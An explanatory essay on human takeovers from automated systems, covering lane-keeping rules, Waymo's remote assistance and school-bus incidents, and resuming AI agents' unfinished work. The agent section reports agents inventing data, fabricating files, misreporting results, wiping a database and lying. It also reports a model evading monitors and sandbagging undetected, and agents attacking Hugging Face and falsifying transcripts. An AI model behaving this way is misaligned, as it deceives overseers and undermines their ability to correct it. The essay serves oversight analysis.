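UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed on a motorway. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving during a transition period. If the driver does not respond, the car begins stopping, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

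The regulation now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second. In ten seconds the car covers

36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 m

If the car then brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared, it needs another v²/2a, or about 217 metres, to stop. If the driver never responds, the car therefore travels almost 580 metres from the start of the request. When the system can foresee a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the request early enough to leave this distance.

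Most drivers can get their hands on the wheel well within ten seconds, but they may need longer to steer steadily. If a driver takes the wheel after three seconds and the steering becomes steady after 30, the car travels 108 metres before the takeover and another 975 metres before it is under stable control. These times are rounded for illustration but are consistent with simulator studies.

The ten seconds also protect drivers only until they take control, because the car then stops driving itself, even if they do not yet understand the traffic. Somebody who grabs the wheel after two seconds gives up the other eight. Using those eight seconds to look around first would lengthen the takeover time but probably make the takeover safer, so a study that ranks drivers or warnings by speed alone could get the order wrong.

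A silent failure provides no transition period at all, because the car does not detect that it needs one.

### Distraction and the kind of hazard

Merat and Louw report on the simulator study mentioned earlier, in which the automation cut out without warning. Each driver made two trips. On one, the driver only had to read words on signs above the road while the car drove. On the other, the driver also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever, which meant looking down and away from the road.

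With the arrows task, drivers took longer to resume control and left their lane more often. Their eyes also moved more erratically after the failure. Merat and Louw think they were searching both the road and the dashboard, which showed whether the automation was on. The drivers needed to know whether they or the automation had control before they could attend to the traffic. The study compared automated trips with and without the task, so the difference measures the effect of the task, not of automation itself.

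Distraction mattered less in a newer simulator experiment, reported in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026). Drivers had to take over with either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle ahead. Each driver faced both hazards with no other task, while holding a conversation and while doing a memory exercise. The researchers recorded the car's movements and the drivers' heart rate, skin response and brain activity, and asked drivers how hard they had worked.

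The type of hazard affected how drivers controlled the car much more than the extra task did, whether that task was conversation or the memory exercise. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian were longer and more variable.

These results don't contradict Merat and Louw's. The arrows task took drivers' eyes off the road, whereas drivers can watch the traffic while they talk or remember things. Azimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which visual tasks such as reading led to fewer glances at the road and slower, less stable takeovers than listening tasks did.

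A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian may stop, turn back or start to run, so a careful driver may slow down and wait to see what the pedestrian does. A regulation that gives every driver the same ten seconds does not allow for this, because the time needed depends on what is on the road, and the designers cannot know that when they choose the number.

### What a takeover request should contain

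Much of the research on takeover requests concerns how early they come and how they attract attention. In the studies that Azimi and colleagues review, combining sound, light and vibration generally gets a faster and more reliable response than a single type of signal. This helps get the driver's hands onto the wheel, but a vibrating seat does not provide information about the surrounding traffic, such as a car approaching from behind.

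*When communication breaks down or what was that?* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2015) applies four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice to the content of the message. A speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what there is evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear and brief.

Eriksson and Stanton apply rules of communication to the cockpit messages on Air France 447. The messages broke the rule about giving enough information by leaving out the airspeed probes, and the rule about relevance by displaying a maximum speed. The message about the change in flight-control law was true and relevant, but it did not explain what the change meant for the pilots. Eriksson and Stanton think that better messages and an angle-of-attack display could have enabled the crew to recover, though one accident can't establish that.

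For cars, they recommend supporting drivers with the information they need for the situation, since somebody who has been reading will not know what the car has been doing. But the rules about giving enough information and being brief pull against each other. Take this spoken request:

"Take over now. Lane markings end in four hundred metres. A van is passing on your left."

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the 17-word message lasts nearly seven seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 245 metres. When the message finishes, the end of the markings is about 155 metres away and the van may already have passed. A display could show the same facts at once and keep them up to date, but the driver would have to look at it instead of the road.

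The message also omits the controller state. If the car has been holding the wheel slightly to one side against a steady crosswind, a driver who takes over with the wheel straight will drift. This is a small version of hidden compensation, and the driver would soon feel it. Describing it would take time better spent on the van. The car could instead fade out its steering gradually, much as bumpless transfer keeps a valve where it was, and the message could cover only what the driver cannot feel.

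### Explanations and confidence

A request could also explain why the car is giving up control. Drivers look for such explanations. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars with assisted driving, 12 of whom had Teslas. All had owned and driven their cars for at least six months, and they had formed theories about what the software could perceive.

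One driver's car tried to stop at the crest of a hill, and he guessed that it could not detect the road beyond. Another had concluded that his car avoided only objects that looked like traffic cones. A third kept the system off on crowded seaside streets because he expected it to work poorly there. Owners used these theories to decide when to trust the car, but had few ways to check them. The theory about the hill may be correct, but if the cause was some other fault, it would be a poor guide to where the car will stop next.

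An explanation from the car could correct a driver's wrong theory, but it could also just make the driver feel better informed. Azimi and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which drivers who felt they had less capacity to spare took longer to take over. If a reassuring explanation makes drivers feel more capable, they might take over sooner without understanding any more, which would look like a success in a study that measured only how quickly drivers took over.

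To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to measure both the quality of drivers' decisions and their confidence, and include some false explanations. Suppose drivers choose the safer lane in 70 of 100 takeovers without an explanation and in 72 with one, while their average confidence rises from 60% to 85%. Then the explanation has mostly added confidence. If confidence rises just as much when the explanation is false, drivers are responding to getting an explanation, regardless of its content. Neither interviews nor a case study such as Eriksson and Stanton's can separate these effects.

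### Simulators, expected failures and short trials

Participants in these experiments usually know that they will have to take over. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment took over three times in ten minutes, while the owner of a reliable car might go months without a failure. People who expect a failure keep watching for it, so experiments probably underestimate how long an unprepared driver takes. Repeated takeovers also give participants practice that an owner would not get.

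Drivers also cannot get hurt in a simulator, so some may pay less attention to the road or try a manoeuvre that would frighten them at 130 km/h in real traffic. Others may concentrate harder than usual because researchers are watching them. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, so the times measured in a simulator are less reliable than a comparison between two groups who drove the same simulator.

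Short exposure also has mixed effects. A session of an hour or two is too short for driving skills to fade, or for drivers to develop the trust that comes from months of faultless driving. But owners also learn where their cars fail, as the man who avoided the seaside streets believed he had. I worry most about drivers whose cars have never failed, because they have had no reason to form a theory about where their cars might fail.

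## Waymo 2026: a remote worker answers a robotaxi's question

A robotaxi has no driver on board to receive a takeover request. When a Waymo robotaxi encounters an ambiguous situation, its software can send a question to a worker in another state or country. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a worker in Michigan answered one of these questions wrongly, and an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

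Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles in six US cities and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link and needs a nearly live view of everything around the car. In remote assistance, a worker supplies a fact or a suggestion while the software keeps driving.

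Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote workers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks can only advise them. Tesla replied that its workers may drive a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied that Waymo does not use remote drivers. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training.

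A Waymo car's software sends each request to an available worker certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. The worker answers or, for harder problems, suggests a path around an obstacle, and the software uses or rejects the advice. The car keeps working while it waits, and according to McNamara the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

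The worker then returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty worldwide, or one for every 43 vehicles, and that they do not watch any vehicle continuously. A worker therefore starts each request without having seen what happened in the minutes before it.

McNamara does not describe what appears on the worker's screen. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its workers can see what the car's software detects, including sounds, and what it is about to do. The software's next action is part of the controller state, and seeing it would show a worker how the car will use the answer.

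### East Oltorf Street, 7:55 a.m.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the Austin incident from video. The bus was heading west and had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (folding stop signs on the driver's side) extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The morning was clear, and no barrier divided the road.

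The Waymo was approaching the bus from the opposite direction, in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The stationary Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right, and then a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

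The Waymo moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

| Established by the NTSB | Still unknown |
|---|---|
| The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out | Whether the worker's screen showed them |
| The wording of the question | What pictures or other information came with it |
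| The worker answered after a fourth car had passed | How long the worker looked before answering |
| The car drove on after the answer | What the software had concluded about the signals, and whether it would have waited without an answer |

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so the right-hand column may stay open until 2027 or 2028.

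### What the question left out

The question combined two facts, so a worker could answer "No" either by mistaking the school bus for an ordinary bus or by recognising it but seeing no lights. Answers to two separate questions would at least have recorded which mistake the worker made.

The wording also did not mention that the car had stopped for the bus, or that answering "No" would let it proceed. A worker trained on this type of request may have known that, but the NTSB does not describe the training.

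The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, and any of them could have briefly blocked the worker's view of the stop arms. Flashing lights are also easy to miss in a still picture. If a lamp is lit for a tenth of each second, a single frame will usually show it dark, while two seconds of video will show two flashes. The worker may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and taken this as evidence that its signals were off. These are guesses, but they call for different remedies, such as a longer clip, another camera angle or a clearer question.

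*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, raises two other possibilities: that a slow connection gave the worker outdated information, and that the worker had no US driver's licence. Neither seems likely. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres. Unless the connection was far slower than that, the delay would matter only if the bus had only just switched on its signals, but several cars had already passed it since the Waymo stopped. The concern about licences applies to Waymo's workers in the Philippines, who make up about half the total, whereas this worker was in Michigan. The worker also didn't need to know traffic law to answer the question, only to recognise the bus and its signals.

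Time pressure is more plausible, though nobody has established it. McNamara writes that Waymo judges its workers on correctness and handling time, and that the average wait for an answer is a matter of seconds. Waymo also suspends a worker's certification immediately after a mistake, until they retrain. Workers therefore have a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to answer quickly, because their handling time counts.

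### One decision instead of the whole car

Unlike in a classic takeover, the software in Austin steered and braked throughout, and the worker made one decision. This avoided some of the difficulties in the earlier cases, because the worker did not need practised manual skills or the tens of seconds that drivers inside a car can take to steady their steering.

The car was also already safe, stopped in front of a bus, and waiting longer would only have delayed it. The remote worker's wrong answer led it to make an illegal manoeuvre instead. The Kuala Lumpur train was similarly safe in its tunnel until somebody drove it the wrong way.

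A wrong "No" is therefore much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road, whereas a wrong "Yes" leaves it waiting beside a parked bus. Waymo could require two workers to agree on a "No", but if both looked at the same picture with a car in front of the stop arm, they would probably make the same mistake. The second worker would then help as little as the signallers' check did on the Cambrian line.

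Waymo's main safeguard is that the software can reject a remote worker's advice. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance. The doubt is justified for questions of this kind, because the car's own sensors can detect a cyclist, but software that asks a question because its sensor data is ambiguous has little basis for rejecting the answer.

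But McNamara also writes that cars ask for help as an extra precaution even when they could proceed confidently. The software in Austin may therefore have had its own good estimate of whether the signals were active. If it had classed them as probably active and still accepted the worker's "No", the fault would lie more with how Waymo's engineers weighted the answer than with the worker who gave it.

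A stricter rule would keep the car still until its own cameras detected the stop arms folding back. But if the cameras could not tell whether the arms had folded back, the car might block the road for a long time, as happened on a large scale in San Francisco three weeks before the Austin incident.

### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions, some with hazard lights blinking (Fortune, 2025).

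According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo confirms that the outage caused a spike in these requests, and that the resulting backlog delayed its remote workers' responses and held up some cars on already congested streets.

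The published numbers do not fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed an answer that took a worker 20 seconds, the total would have been about 39 hours of work. Spread evenly over six hours, that would have kept six or seven people busy, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. So the requests must have arrived in short bursts, taken much longer than usual or been open to only some of the workers. Cars stuck in traffic may also have needed help for other reasons. Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or the length of the waits.

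City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). Waymo told California's regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, notes that someone may have to move one car before another can leave, which is hard to arrange if the company treats each car as independent. A worker who sees only one car's request would not know that its exit depends on the car in front.

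The overload also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests. The people who could have told Waymo which cars were in the way therefore had trouble reaching it, as the Karlsruhe controllers did when they telephoned Zurich.

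Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the roads, and the company complied. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. This reduced the load, as the flight restrictions in London did, but only after the streets had filled. A Waymo representative told the city hearing that the company had not paused at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but not to accept new ones.

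Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes sense for a blackout, because the cars can use one fact about the region to resolve thousands of nearly identical questions. It would not have helped in Austin, where the answer depended on a single bus.

### The recall and the query

The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, had been looking into Waymo and school buses since October 2025. Its first case came from Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off.

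Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the fault to a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car. Waymo finished installing the correction by 17 November.

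The recall report does not mention remote workers. It describes a fault in which the software abandoned a correct stop because of its own faulty prediction. In January, a car abandoned a correct stop after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, and correcting the software's prediction would not have kept the car from acting on that answer.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in December that the updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). But the Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the correction (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and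 from 3 to 7 p.m., and said the company refused. The January incident happened during those hours, at 7:55 a.m.

The NTSB is also examining other Austin cases, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route. It later added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Both agencies are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school and caused minor injuries. A remote worker in Novi became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

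On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. It wrote that most of the school bus incidents counted in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when the correction was complete. NHTSA will look for the causes of those later incidents. It has not said how many involved a remote worker's answer.

The monthly rate of incidents could have fallen after the correction even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA counted incidents for longer than that afterwards. If there were 40 incidents in the two months before the correction and 60 in the six months after, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 10. NHTSA's statement is still good evidence that the recall did not end the problem.

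Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the same article. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires somebody to record and report the incident.

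Waymo also cites its general safety record. McNamara claims that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. That record is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road, but it provides little information about illegal passes that don't hit anyone.

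Peña's comparison with human drivers may be right, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. According to the recall report, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people pass school buses improperly, but the report does not include the rates. Outsiders also cannot calculate the remote workers' error rate, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars receive help.

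## People taking over unfinished work from AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. It might edit files, run commands or send messages, choosing each step based on the last result. When an agent stops partway through a job, somebody has to take on the whole job, whereas a worker in Waymo's remote assistance answers one question and the car does the rest.

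An agent may stop because it reaches a spending limit, keeps repeating a failed step or loses its connection, or because its user interrupts it. The person who takes over usually has more time than a pilot taking over from an autopilot. But the work may be spread over dozens of files and several companies' computers, and much of it probably happened while nobody was watching.

### What an agent leaves behind

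An agent's log lists the commands it issued and the replies it received. A command with no reply shows only what the agent ordered, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. The changed files are better evidence of the current state of the work, but they don't show why the agent changed them or whether it had finished.

Actions in outside systems, such as making a payment, sending an email or changing a setting in another company's software, leave traces in those systems. Restoring the agent's files from a backup does not undo these actions. The agent may also leave a plan, which is useful if the agent kept it up to date, and a summary of its own work. The summary is the easiest of these records to read but also the most prone to error.

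Part of the controller state may already be lost when a person takes over. An agent works from a running text that holds its instructions, its notes and the results of earlier steps. This text has a maximum length, so on a long job the software may shorten or drop the older parts.

### A half-finished database migration

Suppose an online shop has an agent move a million orders from an old database to a new one. The old database stores prices in pounds and the new one in pence. The agent redirects the shop's website so that new orders go straight into the new database, and switches off automatic emails to customers. It then copies the old orders and starts multiplying their prices by 100, in batches of 10,000. It stops partway through, and the last line of its log is "batch 61 started".

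The engineer who takes over cannot tell from this line whether batch 61 went through. If it did, running it again would turn a £20 order into 200,000 pence, or £2,000. If it did not, skipping it would leave the same order at 20 pence. If the database treated the batch as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, the engineer can check whether it went through by comparing one price from the batch with the old database, provided the agent has not deleted the old database.

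Reversing the migration is no simpler. Deleting the new database and pointing the website back to the old one would erase the orders that 850 customers have placed since the agent redirected the website.

| What the engineer must learn | In this example | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the data | Whether batch 61 took effect | Both databases |
| Temporary changes | Customer emails are off until the agent's last step | The plan and the email settings |
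| Recent history | 1,200 old orders had no customer number, so the agent assigned them to an invented customer | The log and the altered orders |
| What to trust | Whether this morning's backup works | A trial restoration |
| Promises to others | The agent asked a payment company to send refunds to the new database, but the request timed out | The payment company |
| Who has control | A scheduled job will resume the conversion at midnight | The server's list of scheduled jobs |

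The invented customer is a case of hidden compensation. The new database rejects orders without a customer number, so the agent supplied one and carried on. All one million old orders are in the new database, so the agent could truthfully report that it copied every order. To find the problem, the engineer would have to compare the customers as well as count the orders.

The midnight job is the most urgent item. If an engineer repaired batch 61 by hand in the afternoon and went home, the job would restart from the last line of the log and multiply the same prices again. So the engineer should first stop everything that is still running, then copy both databases as they stand. Staff on the Cambrian line skipped the copying step and destroyed evidence of what had gone wrong.

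### Does supervising an agent prepare someone to take over?

An engineer who had followed the agent's work would already know some of this. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens people's ability to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

An AI agent's user is also its overseer. The user is trying to get a job done, and the agent keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The reasoning, commands and plans behind each request also arrive faster than anyone can read them. Meanwhile, users' own skills fade, as Bainbridge argued.

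Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, which makes careful review even harder.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), the cited study closest to a takeover, examined how software developers oversee coding agents. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Neither shortcut would reveal the invented customer in the shop, because the customer would not appear in the plan and a test that counted the orders would pass.

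The paper's evidence for loss of skill comes partly from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported signs of deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies after they had worked with AI. The study covered several centres but was observational, so other changes during the same period may explain the result. The paper also cites Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

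There is better evidence that people skim and take shortcuts when supervising agents than that it does lasting harm to their ability to supervise. Skimming alone would be enough to spoil a takeover, because an engineer who approved 60 batches without reading them knows little more about the work than one who arrives after the agent has stopped.

In the paper, Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also dispute the view that better alignment, meaning agents that reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make things worse.

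The remaining view, that clearer explanations and richer logs will solve the problem, is stronger for takeovers than Mitchell and colleagues allow. They partly agree with it, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface cures fatigue. The engineer can deal with the switched-off emails without rare skill, as long as there is a record that they are off. Skill matters more for the invented customer, because somebody has to suspect that a correct total can hide bad data.

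The paper's proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and deliberate errors planted in an agent's work to test whether the overseer notices. Another is to share long tasks between people in shifts. This would reduce fatigue, but every change of shift is another handover to someone who has not seen the recent history. If the agent stops before anyone removes a planted error, the engineer inherits it along with the accidental ones. The paper gives no figures for how quickly people can resume an agent's unfinished work, or how often they get it right.

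### Why an agent's own account may mislead

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, can be an inaccurate record of the controller state, because nothing guarantees that the stated reasoning caused the action. For example, the shop's agent might write that it was "fixing a formatting error" when it invented a customer. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this problem by Yanda Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

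An agent's report to its user can also conceal a failure. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues found that agents facing obstacles presented unsupported results, substituted other sources for unavailable ones, or fabricated files. A fabricated file is worse than a false sentence in a summary, because an engineer would normally check the summary against the files. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2025 news report of a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a live database and then gave a false account of what had happened. Anyone repairing such damage would have to examine the database and its backups to find out what was missing.

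Companies that build agents use the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and it has recently become less useful for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning and actions than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the model's technical documentation, "a substantial decrease".

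These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide. The company also found no evidence that Astra concealed messages inside ordinary text, and considers it better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Flags are harder to interpret when a model gets better at evading monitors, and the overview does not explain how the flagging worked.

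An engineer taking over from Astra is therefore more likely to be dealing with an honest mistake than with deception. OpenAI's statement is about misbehaviour, so it is unclear whether the model's reasoning has also become a poorer guide to honest mistakes. In either case, the engineer should trust the databases most, then the log, then the summary. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions, but that record can be enormous.

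### Reading 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators needed to understand the agents' work rather than continue it, but a person taking over from so many agents would face the same material.

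Reading each item for ten seconds would take

70,000 × 10 s = 700,000 s ≈ 194 hours

or nearly five 40-hour weeks. The investigators were at OpenAI for six days. If all three had read for ten hours every day, they would have had 180 hours between them. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and METR describes every one as extremely long. Half an hour on each would add 650 hours.

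Sampling would not have solved the problem. If 20 of the 70,000 messages were essential, someone could read 1,000 messages at random in less than three hours but would have only about a 25% chance of seeing any of the 20. So the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models.

The records also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. If that rate held for all 1,300 transcripts, about 90 would contain false passages, and a reader could not easily tell which.

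More reading time would not have prevented every misunderstanding. The investigators first thought a recurring word in the messages was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. The shop's engineer has until midnight, but METR acknowledges that a full investigation of misbehaviour by agents could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

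A colleague is also unlikely to have read the record already. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside leading AI companies. ("Handoff" here means people giving work to agents, the reverse of a takeover.) At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These figures count what the companies' monitoring systems pass to a person, so they probably leave out what engineers read of their own agents' work.

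### A protocol for handing over

Software can also prepare the handover. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) adds a second, smaller agent that watches the first and calls a person when it expects a failure. It calls when the first agent repeats itself (for example, by making the same request three times), takes unusually long, or has a task that seems too complex or ambiguous.

The person receives the full conversation, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the first agent failed. A second agent adds a summary of the first agent's "thinking process", including what it was trying to do, why it could not continue and which trigger applied.

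Xu compared automated runs with and without the monitor.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 517 |
| Successes | 388 (75.78%) | 432 (83.56%) |
| Handoffs to a person | 0 | 3 |
| Total time for all runs | 0.0051 seconds | 0.0638 seconds |

Xu attributes the higher success rate to the monitor's ability to identify failures and hand them off. But there were only three handoffs, and Xu counts one of them as a success. Without that success, the monitored agent would have succeeded in 431 of 517 runs, or 83.37%. Handoffs can therefore explain at most 0.2 percentage points of the 7.8-point gain.

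A language model could not produce replies for 517 runs in the reported 0.0638 seconds, and a person could not read one sentence in that time. Unless the figures are wrong, the runs were simulations, so they provide no evidence of how well a person would use the information.

The protocol would still give the shop's engineer a better start than a bare log, because it includes the original request and a reason for stopping. But it does not specifically require a list of temporary changes, scheduled jobs, unanswered requests to other companies or promises to customers. "The state of the task" could mean all of these or only "batch 61 started". The protocol also does not identify which steps the person can reverse. The trigger is only a symptom. A message that the agent sent the same request three times does not explain why the request failed, and the cockpit messages on Air France 447 had the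 same weakness.

A summary written at the moment of failure also depends on the monitor still working. It would be safer for the agent to record each change before making it and confirm it afterwards. Databases use a similar method, called write-ahead logging, to recover after a crash. The engineer could then start with the unconfirmed entries, which in the shop would be batch 61 and the request to the payment company. An entry for the emails, marked as temporary, would also still be open.

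The quality of the record also affects whether a person should take over at all. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model a person and a machine that take turns in control. In simplified form, let S be the saving if the person takes control, h the cost of trying to take over and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. Trying is worthwhile if

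p × S > h

Suppose human control would save ten hours of trouble and p is 0.5. The attempt is then worthwhile if its burden, h, is four hours, but not if it is six. Banik and Hovakimyan, who tested their method by controlling the altitude of a small drone, treat h as a known quantity that covers mental effort and the risk of the transition. With an agent's unfinished work, much of h is the time spent finding out what the agent did. If the agent's work is poorly recorded, it can therefore be reasonable to leave the job with the agent even when it is doing it badly.

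### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, including the 2026 amendments. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

| Overseers must be able to | What this leaves open at a takeover |
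|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | What it did on this occasion |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Which parts of this record are wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | What it did besides producing output |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Which actions are reversible, and in what order |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | What it left unfinished |

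Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention what information a person should receive when taking over from an AI system. An overseer must be able to stop the system, but the article does not require the system to list the steps it has completed, the temporary changes it has made or its commitments to others. A regulator might argue that nobody can properly reverse an output without such a list, but the article does not make this explicit.

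The requirement for a "safe state" helps only if the provider interprets it broadly. A database that stops between two batches is safe in that no data is corrupt, but the shop is still not sending emails, and its refunds may be going to the wrong place.

Other articles may supply some of the missing information. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists record keeping and transparency among the separate duties in Articles 9 to 13 and 15. These duties make it more likely that a log exists, but a complete log can still be too long to read for someone who has to act the same day.

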